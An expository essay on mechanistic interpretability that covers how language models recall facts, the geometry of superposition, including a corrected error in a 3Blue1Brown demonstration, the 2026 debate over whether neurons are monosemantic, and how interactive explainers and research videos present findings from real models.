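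Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so one possible objection is that success varied too little for tracing to predict it. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

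They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer before. Causal tracing may still correctly show where information passes through the model, which is a different question. The experiments covered only simple facts in short English prompts, and larger models may behave differently.

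### How attention contributes to recall

The chapter's calculation ends with basketball encoded in the vector for "Jordan". Attention still has to move that information to the vector for "of", the last word of the prompt.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this step with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose combined contributions favor the right answer. Some attention heads copy an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else. The Google DeepMind team guesses that the wording of the prompt separately makes all sports more likely. "Basketball" would then be the most likely answer because both the athlete's name and the question raise its probability.

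In some models, attention may also do part of the lookup. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied mainly on early MLP blocks, as earlier work had found. In Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention contributed more.

The evidence for this difference is mixed. Restoring early attention in the Qwen models had a large effect, but blocking it during causal tracing had very little. Choe and colleagues concluded that this way of blocking was too weak, so they set the outputs to zero instead, and that test supported their result. They may well be right, but the case would be stronger if the original tests had agreed.

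### Neurons for famous names

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found the closest match to the chapter's neuron in a trained model. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, they identified the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently to the name. For 99% of the subjects, that neuron was in one of the first six of the model's 28 layers.

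To test the neuron for Barack Obama, the researchers multiplied its value by −3. A score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Reversing a neuron is harsher than ordinary ablation, because it subtracts the neuron's usual contribution instead of leaving it out. The result shows that reversing the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that the model needs the neuron to recall facts about Obama.

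Turning a neuron on is a better test of whether it can retrieve facts by itself. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for all the subjects, and activated one subject's neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another subject's neuron. The 63% is probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the best strength for each subject, but that doesn't explain such a large difference.

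Some of these neurons don't behave like the chapter's AND gate. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid led to the same neuron, which passed the test for both. Troy and Helen of Troy also shared one. A gate that needed the full name would distinguish the two names in each pair, so these neurons may depend heavily on the last word. But they don't require an exact spelling. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and the names for Paris in several languages also shared one.

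Michael Jordan isn't among the 48 people on the list. The neurons for only 26 of those people passed the test, compared with 56 out of 82 for places. The results were also weaker in the other model families, and Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be one reason. The clearest neurons appeared in Qwen, where Choe and colleagues found early attention to be so important. The two findings could be compatible if attention first assembles the name and the neuron then responds to it.

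## An error in an animated demonstration: how many ideas fit in a vector space

The Michael Jordan neuron only works if the directions for "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball" are nearly perpendicular. Near the end of the same chapter, Sanderson asks how many nearly perpendicular directions one vector space can hold, and runs a short program to show that the number is surprisingly large. The program had a bug, and the result it seemed to produce is mathematically impossible. His general point is still correct, because a space as large as GPT-3's does have room for an enormous number of such directions. Whether models use that room for their neurons is less certain, and the evidence has shifted since the video came out.

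### Why a model might settle for nearly perpendicular

Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other. If the "Michael" and "basketball" directions are perpendicular, adding the "basketball" direction to a vector doesn't change its dot product with "Michael", so later parts of the model can read either one without picking up the other.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, you can draw two perpendicular arrows, but no third arrow perpendicular to both. More generally, suppose one vector in a perpendicular set were a sum of multiples of the others. Its dot product with itself would then be a sum of zeros, which is impossible for a vector with nonzero length. So each vector in the set adds a dimension. GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can therefore hold only 12,288 perfectly separate features, which isn't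 many for a model that represents so many people, places and programming languages.

Superposition gets round this limit by allowing directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, every other feature whose direction points partly the same way looks slightly present too.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network would make that tradeoff. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list, for example 20 values into 5, and then reconstruct the original. When the features were always present, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

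An example with two features shows why rarity matters. Suppose the network stores features A and B in one number, A minus B. It reads A by applying ReLU to that number, and B by flipping the sign first. If A is 1 and B is absent, the number is 1, which reads back correctly as A = 1 and B = 0. If both are 1, the number is 0 and the network loses both. When each feature is independently present half the time, both are present in a quarter of cases. When each is present 1% of the time, both are present in one case in 10,000, so storing the second feature adds almost no error.

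Without ReLU, the same networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. Most features of text are probably rare in the required sense; few sentences mention Michael Jordan, for example. But Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what their results imply for real networks.

### What viewers saw

In the video, Sanderson takes "nearly perpendicular" to mean between 89 and 91 degrees apart. The program creates 10,000 random vectors of 100 numbers each and plots the angle between every pair. These angles already cluster around 90 degrees. The program then repeatedly nudges the vectors to make them more perpendicular. By the end, Sanderson has to zoom in on the plot, because all the angles seem to lie between 89 and 91 degrees.

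In a correction to the text version of the lesson, Sanderson explains that some pairs of vectors had ended up with dot products near 1 or −1, "hiding in the wings of the plot". These vectors pointed in almost the same or almost opposite directions, so they were far from perpendicular. This happened because the cost function, the quantity the program is designed to reduce, barely penalized such pairs.

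Sanderson doesn't give the formula for the loss, but a natural-looking choice would fail in just this way. Suppose the loss is the sum of the cosines of the angles between pairs of vectors, ignoring their signs. (For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.) The 10,000 vectors form 49,995,000 pairs, and random ones have an average cosine of about 0.08, so the loss starts at about 4 million. If the vectors are instead sorted into 100 bundles of 100, with each bundle pointing along a different one of 100 perpendicular axes, pairs from different bundles add nothing to the loss. The 495,000 pairs within bundles add 1 each, so the total falls to about an eighth of its starting value. A program that minimises this loss should therefore make many of the vectors point in the same direction. Squaring the cosines wouldn't fix this, because the bundles would then have no higher a loss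 than the best possible even spread. The loss has to weight large cosines more heavily than that, for example by taking fourth powers.

The correction also gives the wrong number of vectors. It says that 100,000 can't fit into 100 dimensions this way, but the program used 10,000, the number in both the narration and the text just above the correction. The conclusion still holds, because even 104 vectors would be too many.

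### The limit in 100 dimensions

A result called the Welch bound shows how far the demonstration was from being possible. For N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, where N is larger than d, the largest cosine between any two, ignoring signs, is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

The proof uses the average over all pairs instead of the worst pair. The cosines form an N-by-N grid, with ones on the diagonal because each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. The grid has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to N. The sum of all the squared cosines equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least N²/d because it is smallest when d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, N(N − 1), gives the expression under the square root. The average squared cosine between different vectors is at least this value, and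 the largest can't be smaller than the average.

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least 0.0099, so some pair has a cosine of at least 0.0995 in absolute value. The angle between those two vectors is at most 84.3 degrees, or at least 95.7 degrees if the cosine is negative. Random vectors already have an average squared cosine of 0.01, so the program could barely lower the average and could only reduce the extreme values by spreading the squared cosines more evenly across pairs.

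At 89 degrees the cosine is 0.0175, and the formula allows at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions, three more than strict perpendicularity allows. The text version relaxes the definition to between 85 and 95 degrees, which still allows no more than 412.

The average also gives a minimum for the number of pairs outside the range. A pair between 89 and 91 degrees has a squared cosine of at most 0.0003, so at least 480,000 other pairs are needed to make up the rest of the required total. Sanderson calls them "a few pairs" in his correction, which is fair as a proportion, since they could be as little as 1% of all pairs. A proportion that small would also explain why the plot looked so convincing.

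### Room in a space the size of GPT-3's

High-dimensional spaces have room for more nearly perpendicular vectors because sign agreements and disagreements between random vectors mostly cancel. If two vectors have entries of equal size, with signs chosen by coin flips, their cosine is the number of dimensions where the signs agree, minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the typical difference is 10, which gives a cosine of 0.1 and an angle about 6 degrees from perpendicular. With GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the typical difference is only about 111, which gives a cosine of about 0.009 and an angle about half a degree from perpendicular.

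The blog post *Morning Coffee* reports a check of this kind on 100,000 random vectors in 12,000 dimensions, which no program had adjusted. Among the about 5 billion pairs, the smallest angle was 86.75 degrees.

At least 10 billion vectors fit in GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional space with every pair between 85 and 95 degrees apart. The chance that two random vectors in d dimensions have a cosine larger than c, ignoring signs, is at most 2e^(−dc²/2). For 85 degrees, c is 0.087, so in 12,288 dimensions the chance is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. Ten billion vectors form 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so on average at most about half a pair falls outside the range. Because this average is below one, some sets of 10 billion vectors must have no pairs outside it.

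That estimate is conservative because it requires a random set in which no pair breaks the rule. Starting with more random vectors and removing one from each pair that breaks the rule gives a larger set. Among 4 × 10¹⁹ random vectors, roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ pairs break it, so more than 3 × 10¹⁹ vectors remain.

The correction quotes figures from Nick Yoder, a viewer who explored the question and wrote in. These figures can be checked independently using the discarding method, which produces about e^(dc²/2)/4 vectors.

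| Allowed angles | Dimensions | Yoder's figure | Random vectors, with offenders discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85° to 95° | 12,288 | well over 40 billion, likely more than 10¹⁷ | more than 10¹⁹ |
| 85° to 95° | 116,000 | well over 10¹⁰⁰, likely more than 10¹⁶⁰ | more than 10¹⁹⁰ |
| 89° to 91° | 250,000 | roughly where things start to "get interesting" | almost 10¹⁶ |

Yoder's figures for 85 degrees are therefore safe and, if anything, too low. The figure of 250,000 dimensions seems higher than necessary, because the discarding method already yields more vectors than dimensions at about 84,000 dimensions. But Yoder is right that one degree is a very tight limit. The exponent contains the square of the cosine, so reducing the allowed deviation from five degrees to one makes the exponent about 25 times smaller. A space needs about 306,000 dimensions at 89 degrees to match the guarantee that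 12,288 dimensions give at 85. The demonstration failed because it used this tight limit in a space with too few dimensions.

Yoder's longer article on the subject was less well received in *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, a discussion thread started by lawrenceyan. One commenter, cgadski, pointed out that mathematicians study this problem as spherical codes, that the article cites none of their work, and that its inconsistencies cast doubt on its conclusions. These criticisms of the article may be fair, but the figures in Sanderson's correction remain valid.

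These numbers also support Sanderson's statement that a space with ten times as many dimensions can hold far more than ten times as many ideas. *how much superposition is there* similarly finds that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions interfere much less than 100,000 concepts in GPT-2's 768.

With so much room, a model is more likely to be limited by how many features can be active at once. If 1,000 random directions are active together in GPT-3's space, their combined interference with any other direction is typically about 0.29, where 1 is a feature at full strength. With 10,000 active, it is about 0.9, which makes a present feature hard to distinguish from an absent one. A model also may not use all the available room, because many ideas are related and it can be useful for "king" and "queen" to share part of a direction.

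### Interference in the Michael Jordan neuron

Sanderson's example shows what interference does and how a network can deal with it. The neuron adds a vector's dot products with "Michael" and "Jordan", subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If all the directions are 85 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of 0.087.

The vector for Michael Phelps is the sum of "Michael" and "Phelps". "Michael" matches itself and contributes 1. The other three combinations (Michael with Phelps, Jordan with Michael, Jordan with Phelps) contribute 0.087 each, for a total of 1.26. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.26, so the block adds 0.26 times the basketball direction to Phelps's vector. Subtracting 1.3 instead removes the error.

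| What the vector contains | Perpendicular, subtract 1 | 85° apart, subtract 1 | 85° apart, subtract 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Jordan | 1 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Michael and Phelps | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Six unrelated features | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Elhage and colleagues describe the same method in their toy networks, where a negative bias removes small amounts of noise. The method also lowers Jordan's own signal to 0.87, and removing more noise also removes more of the weaker signals.

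The last row is a worst case. Six unrelated features can switch the neuron on without either name being present, but only if all twelve dot products are positive. If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.3 in magnitude instead of 1.05. Typical pairs of random directions in GPT-3's space are also much closer to perpendicular than 85 degrees.

### Do single neurons stand for one thing?

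Sanderson then applies the same geometry to neurons. If features are nearly perpendicular directions in the activation space of the roughly 50,000 neurons in a GPT-3 block, the block could represent far more than 50,000 features, and each would appear as a combination of active neurons instead of a single one. This is his explanation for the claim that individual neurons very rarely represent one clean feature.

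That was a fair account of the evidence in 2024. Elhage and colleagues had written that clean neurons seemed rare in language models, and two studies from 2023 supported this. In one, from Anthropic, the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 on a 14-point scale of interpretability. The other, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

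Both figures come from an essay that argues against the conclusion people drew from them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata looks at neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. These neurons can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

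Cammarata, whose video inspired Nanda's walkthroughs, helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. A well-known neuron in this network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. But when Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons became coarser, so that one covered many kinds of car, but they still didn't mix unrelated things.

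Cammarata thinks many of the apparently unrelated jobs that a neuron does in a language model developed from a single one. One neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection would be hard to guess from the trained neuron alone.

The essay acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one topic or three is partly a matter of taste. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers still understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

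Predicting when a neuron will fire is a better test than asking whether its examples seem related. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model. A second model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some do have several meanings, according to the paper.

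Tigges and colleagues also kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So a complete explanation of one prediction could be very long, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The study didn't test the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do that next.

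Anthropic published related evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it adds "John".

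Even so, the Michael Jordan neuron still isn't a realistic picture of how models store facts. The "John" neuron has one clear output, but it contributes to at least two unrelated facts and can't store either by itself. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Sanderson's "very rarely" now looks too strong for neurons in general, but he was right to warn viewers against expecting one neuron per fact.

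### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

Superposition could still be common outside the neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron with several meanings from a space with more features than dimensions, two ideas that people often confuse. The second can happen in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination, with something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Part of the argument is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs the compression more. In GPT-3, for example, 4.7 million neurons each add a column to a residual stream with 12,288 dimensions. With 384 columns for every dimension, most of them couldn't be perpendicular to one another, even if each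 neuron represented only one idea.

Elhage and colleagues point out that no single entry of a word embedding is special, because someone could rotate the embedding, undo the rotation in the next step and get an identical model. Neurons are different because each neuron's value passes through a nonlinear function, which breaks this symmetry and may encourage features to line up with individual neurons.

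These calculations all assume that a feature is a direction, which some researchers dispute. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added to a model at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer a model towards one task but, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt acknowledges that simple methods based on directions often work well. But if a vector's length can change its meaning, the number of directions doesn't exactly match the number of ideas.

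### Who sees the correction?

Sanderson and Sun put the correction in the text version of the lesson, under the heading "A Quick Demo", directly after the plot it corrects. A reader therefore sees the impressive result before learning how a badly chosen cost function produced it. For anyone who wants to do this kind of work, the bug is arguably more instructive than a working demonstration would have been.

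The video's narration has no correction. Sanderson goes straight from the plot to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the theorem he cites for exponential growth, and viewers have no reason to suspect the two don't match. Someone who has just watched the lesson is unlikely to read the text version, so the correction probably reaches mainly people who look up a detail or, like Yoder, try the numbers themselves, and they were the most likely to notice the problem anyway.

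The error probably does little harm to viewers who remember only that large spaces hold a surprising number of ideas. It matters more to viewers who remember the numbers, because 100 dimensions would seem like plenty to them. The text version is less careful than the video in saying that language models "benefit" from nearly perpendicular directions, where the video says they "might benefit". The text also still says that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature, without mentioning the evidence from 2026.

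## Explainers that show measurements from real models

Sanderson's faulty demonstration used random vectors and no language model, but other explainers show numbers from inside a trained model. *Transformer Explainer* runs GPT-2 small in a web page and displays the model's arithmetic. A video from the YouTube channel Welch Labs covers features that researchers extracted from Google's Gemma, and Anthropic's article and short video on Claude 3.5 Haiku describe the steps by which the model reached particular answers. Explainers that interpret the arithmetic more heavily depend more on their makers' choices and are harder for viewers to check.

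### GPT-2 in a browser tab

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Transformer Explainer* for beginners, and it has had more than 490,000 users. The browser downloads GPT-2 small on the first visit, then runs it on whatever text the viewer types. Coloured bands trace the tokens' vectors from the embedding table to the prediction. Clicking on the attention step opens an animation of queries and keys combining into scores, and hovering over a score shows its value.

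Someone who types in the Mary sentence can therefore see for themselves what GPT-2 predicts and page through all 144 heads to see where each one attends.

Viewers can also change the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the two most likely next words are "visualize" and "create". At a low temperature, their probabilities are 73.3% and 15.7%, a ratio of 4.67. At a high temperature, they are 22.3% and 20.6%, a ratio of 1.08. The high temperature must be about 20 times the low one, since 1.08 to the 20th power is about 4.67.

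Cho and colleagues hope that trying this will stop people from thinking of temperature as a creativity control, but one person in their study who praised the slider still described it as setting "how much creativity I want it to have".

The tool simplifies its visuals more than its arithmetic. It shows one layer and one head at a time, and represents large matrices as small patches of colour that don't show the actual numbers. It draws residual connections as thin lines because instructors warned that such details could overwhelm beginners. That seems sensible for a first lesson, but those lines represent the residual stream, which interpretability researchers treat as the model's main channel. Beginners who go on to read that research will need to treat the residual stream as central.

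Viewers can change the text and how the program picks a token, but they can't switch off a head. They may see a head attend to "Mary" without knowing whether the prediction depends on that head. Wang and colleagues needed ablations to find that out.

### A test with 90 learners

To test whether the tool teaches people anything, Cho and colleagues recruited 90 people online who knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn how it works. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, an illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or 3Blue1Brown's transformer series. They had first cut irrelevant material from the post and the videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions.

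The tool's users got 73.3% of the answers right. Both other groups did significantly worse (p = 0.021 for each comparison), but the video group rated its understanding about as highly as the tool's users did.

This is fairly good evidence, because the researchers assigned people at random and compared the tool with popular teaching material. However, they used one-sided tests, which check only whether the tool was better. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For questions about attention, the p-value was above the threshold even with a one-sided test (p = 0.056), so the study doesn't show that the tool teaches attention better than Sanderson does.

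Two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning goals and review the quiz also co-wrote the paper. The team excluded 38 of the 128 participants for rushing, barely using the material, or failing simple questions about it. This could distort the comparison if one group lost more people than another. The quiz left out the detailed mathematics, and because participants took it immediately after the lesson, it didn't measure what they remembered a month later.

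The tool's users did comparatively badly on MLP blocks, the only topic without its own interactive view. This fits the idea that experimenting helps people learn, although MLP blocks may just be harder to understand. Users rated a guided text tour as the most helpful feature, ahead of typing in their own sentences. Cho and colleagues had added the tour after some people in an earlier trial found it hard to get started. Beginners seem to get limited use out of a real model until they are told where to look.

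### Features extracted from Gemma

A model computes attention weights and probabilities whenever it runs, so an explainer only has to display them. But researchers need a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the model's features. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI* (2024) introduces sparse autoencoders using a 26-layer version of Gemma.

Ameisen gave Latent Space a simple picture of how an autoencoder works. Suppose a model uses two neurons to store five concepts, as directions arranged like the spokes of a wheel. The autoencoder turns the two neurons' values into five numbers, one for each concept, and then estimates the original two values from them. Training penalises errors in those estimates and having many of the five numbers active at once. A vector that points along the second spoke should therefore become 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

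This works only if the model stores features as directions. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page, states this assumption, but only for "at least some" of a network's features. The video's reason for using autoencoders also needs updating. It says neurons in language models respond to seemingly unrelated concepts, but the 2026 neuron studies suggest this is less common than researchers thought.

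Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of these autoencoders on its Gemma 2 models and released them as Gemma Scope. Together they have more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. About nine minutes into the video, Welch Labs covers steering a model with its features, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) demo lets beginners explore features in Gemma 2 2B. The interactive article *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) provides a searchable map of 16,384 features. Steering gives a rough check on a feature's label. If turning up a feature labeled "cats" makes the model write about cats, the label is probably at least close.

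The labels need checking because an autoencoder only numbers its features. Hussein and colleagues describe a common way to name them, which is to collect passages that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer can depend on which model does the labelling and how. Feature 15811 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has three labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features:

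| Model that wrote the label | Label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | references to specific locations and geographical features |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Welsh locations, people, and mythology |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | welsh and wales |

A viewer who saw only the first label would expect the feature to respond to Peru. The measurements are real and all three labels describe the same feature, but each label would give viewers a different idea of what the model represents.

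The labels people give features can be inexact too. According to Ameisen, Anthropic's researchers later realised that the feature behind Golden Gate Claude represented awe at the bridge's beauty more than the bridge itself. That would explain why the model's replies were effusive about the bridge's "international orange" paint rather than just mentioning it.

### What the autoencoder misses

The "dark matter" in the video's title is Olah's term for features that researchers believe are in a model but haven't managed to extract. Welch Labs mentions it in the first 90 seconds, so viewers hear that the method is incomplete before they learn how it works. 3Blue1Brown's chapter on stored facts gives its main caveat after the example.

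An autoencoder's reconstruction never quite matches the original vector, so part of what it misses can be measured. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages, and that a simple linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original vector. The error therefore has structure and may not come only from rare features that a small autoencoder has no room for, so increasing its size may not be enough to remove the error.

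A map of features shows none of this, because it can only plot what the autoencoder found. Hussein and colleagues' map has a large region for programming and code, which they think reflects the training data. A viewer could reasonably conclude that Gemma has many features for code, but not that the map covers everything Gemma represents.

Google DeepMind has since released a larger set of autoencoders for Gemma 3, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritized fundamental research on these tools. Autoencoders may be more useful for exploring a model than for explaining it fully.

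### The steps behind Claude's answers

Anthropic tried to explain how features work together in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article about Claude 3.5 Haiku. A polished two-minute video accompanied the research. Ameisen confirmed to Latent Space that the video was for a very wide audience.

The article's diagrams summarise attribution graphs, the feature graphs that Ameisen walked Latent Space's hosts through. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another.

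Many of the article's examples include an experiment. The example on planning rhymes uses a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the planned rhyme, the second line ended in "habit" instead. They had expected to show that Claude didn't plan its rhymes, so they can't have just picked the result they hoped for.

In another example, Claude adds 36 and 59. Anthropic found one set of features that estimates the answer and another that works out its last digit. An estimate in the low to mid nineties and a last digit of 5, for instance, would give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. The article doesn't report switching off either set of features, so readers have less reason to trust its account of addition than its account of rhymes.

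Sanderson and Sun's neuron shows how a model could look up Michael Jordan's sport. Anthropic also used Jordan as an example when it studied what determines whether Claude answers a question at all. It found that Claude's default is to say it doesn't have enough information. Features for well-known names suppress this default, so Claude answers a question about Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

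Anthropic states the method's limits before presenting the examples. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours. Anthropic also calls the examples "some of the most striking" findings, which signals that they aren't typical, but it doesn't report how many other prompts produced graphs that nobody could interpret.

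Retellings can easily leave out those limits. Kahn (2025) and Willison (2025) both covered the article on the day it came out. In Fortune, under the headline *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn reported that the researchers said they had made a fundamental breakthrough in understanding "exactly how" language models work. In its article, Anthropic claims "significant progress" and says it doesn't understand how models do most of what they do. Willison kept more of the article's caution, describing the overlap between circuits for different languages as "hinting at" a general ability.

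Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters. They can make similar graphs for open models with Circuit Tracer, a public tool. According to Neuronpedia, the tool's developer has been extending it to work with any transformer. Outsiders could use it to look for a "Texas" step when another model answers the question about Dallas. Finding one would make Anthropic's account more plausible but wouldn't confirm it for Claude.

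### A small model with little left unexplained

Welch Labs later chose a model that researchers understand far better. *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) is about a small network that learned modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic that Nanda reverse-engineered. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3. The hour hand is at 240° at 8 o'clock and 210° at 7 o'clock. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock.

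The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents them by their sines and cosines and relies on the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 8 and 7, both products on the right are about 0.43, so the result is 0, which is the cosine of 90°.

In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda says that this explanation predicts neurons confined to a 6-dimensional part of a space with about 12,000 dimensions, and that this is very close to what the network does. Ablating the parts that matter according to the explanation badly damages performance, while ablating everything else slightly improves it. Nobody has an explanation of Gemma or Claude that comes close to passing such a test.

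Even here, "actually understand" is a slight overstatement. In a review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the original write-up, Nanda says that some details of the network remain unclear and that people often overrate the work. The video can show a nearly complete explanation because Nanda picked an unusually easy case, so it is weak evidence that larger models will be equally understandable.

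### Real data and invented examples

A selection of real measurements can also mislead. Sanderson and Sun tell viewers that their adjective head is imaginary. Suppose a teacher wanted a real example and used a screenshot of a previous-token head in GPT-2 processing "a blue creature". The numbers would be real, but the teacher would be wrong to call it an adjective head, because it attends to the previous token whether or not that token is an adjective.

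With *Transformer Explainer*, a sceptical viewer could catch the teacher's mistake by adding a second adjective, which the head would skip. This requires access to the model and some idea of what else the head might be doing, and beginners usually lack that idea.

Hussein and colleagues use both invented and real examples in one article. Readers first learn to label features by practising on an "illustrative dataset", so the exercise can be short and clear. They then explore a map of Gemma's real features and see how untidy the results can be.

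## What watching research teaches that papers leave out

Explainers and most papers present finished results. Nanda's recordings also show the process of reaching them, as do the talks and walkthroughs to a lesser extent.

| | In a typical paper | In the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The order that makes the argument clearest | Nanda struggles to train his model before he can analyse it |
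| Dead ends | Few or none | He looks for the cause of his loss spikes and doesn't find it |
| Time spent | Seldom stated | That search takes about 15 minutes |
| Bugs | Gone by publication | "max" where the code needed "min" |
| Changes of mind | The final view | Ameisen hadn't assumed that models plan their rhymes |
| Tool habits | The names of the software | Copilot fills in code that Nanda doesn't explain |
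| Doubts | A section on limitations | Conmy mentions that GPT-Neo seems to have backup heads, which counts against his team's guess about dropout |

Researchers could put most of this in writing, and they probably leave it out of papers more from custom than because of the medium. Google DeepMind's posts on factual recall describe two explanations that failed and give the number of months the team spent, and the Mary paper reports the test its circuit failed.

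A researcher's moment-to-moment decisions are hard to write down, such as which plot to make next, whether to stop for an odd result, and when to give up. If video has a real advantage over text, it is probably that viewers can watch these decisions being made.

### Three ways of working

When The Inside View asked Nanda in 2023 how he finds algorithms in a model's parameters, he recommended his recordings, then described three modes of research.

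In the first mode, he guesses what the model is doing, works out what else should be true if he is right, and checks. When this goes well enough to make him nervous, he slips into the second mode, where he starts to suspect himself of wishful thinking and looks for experiments that would prove him wrong. The third is for when he is too confused to have a guess. He plots things and follows his curiosity with no real plan, to gain the "surface area" he recommended to Baker. Nanda says this mode has been his most productive and that his biggest insights seem to come from it.

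The interviewer objected that Nanda had advised people on another podcast to stay willing to be surprised, which seems to conflict with starting from a guess. Nanda thinks people need both, because someone with no expectations will find it hard to notice that a result is surprising. He suggests having at least two hypotheses and assuming they are all probably wrong.

Nanda's work on a model trained to play the board game Othello is a good example. Earlier researchers had shown that the model keeps track of the board, but linear probes couldn't find which squares held black pieces and which held white. Nanda expected models to represent such things as directions, so he found this odd. He discovered that the model instead has directions for whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, which is more useful to it because it plays both colours.

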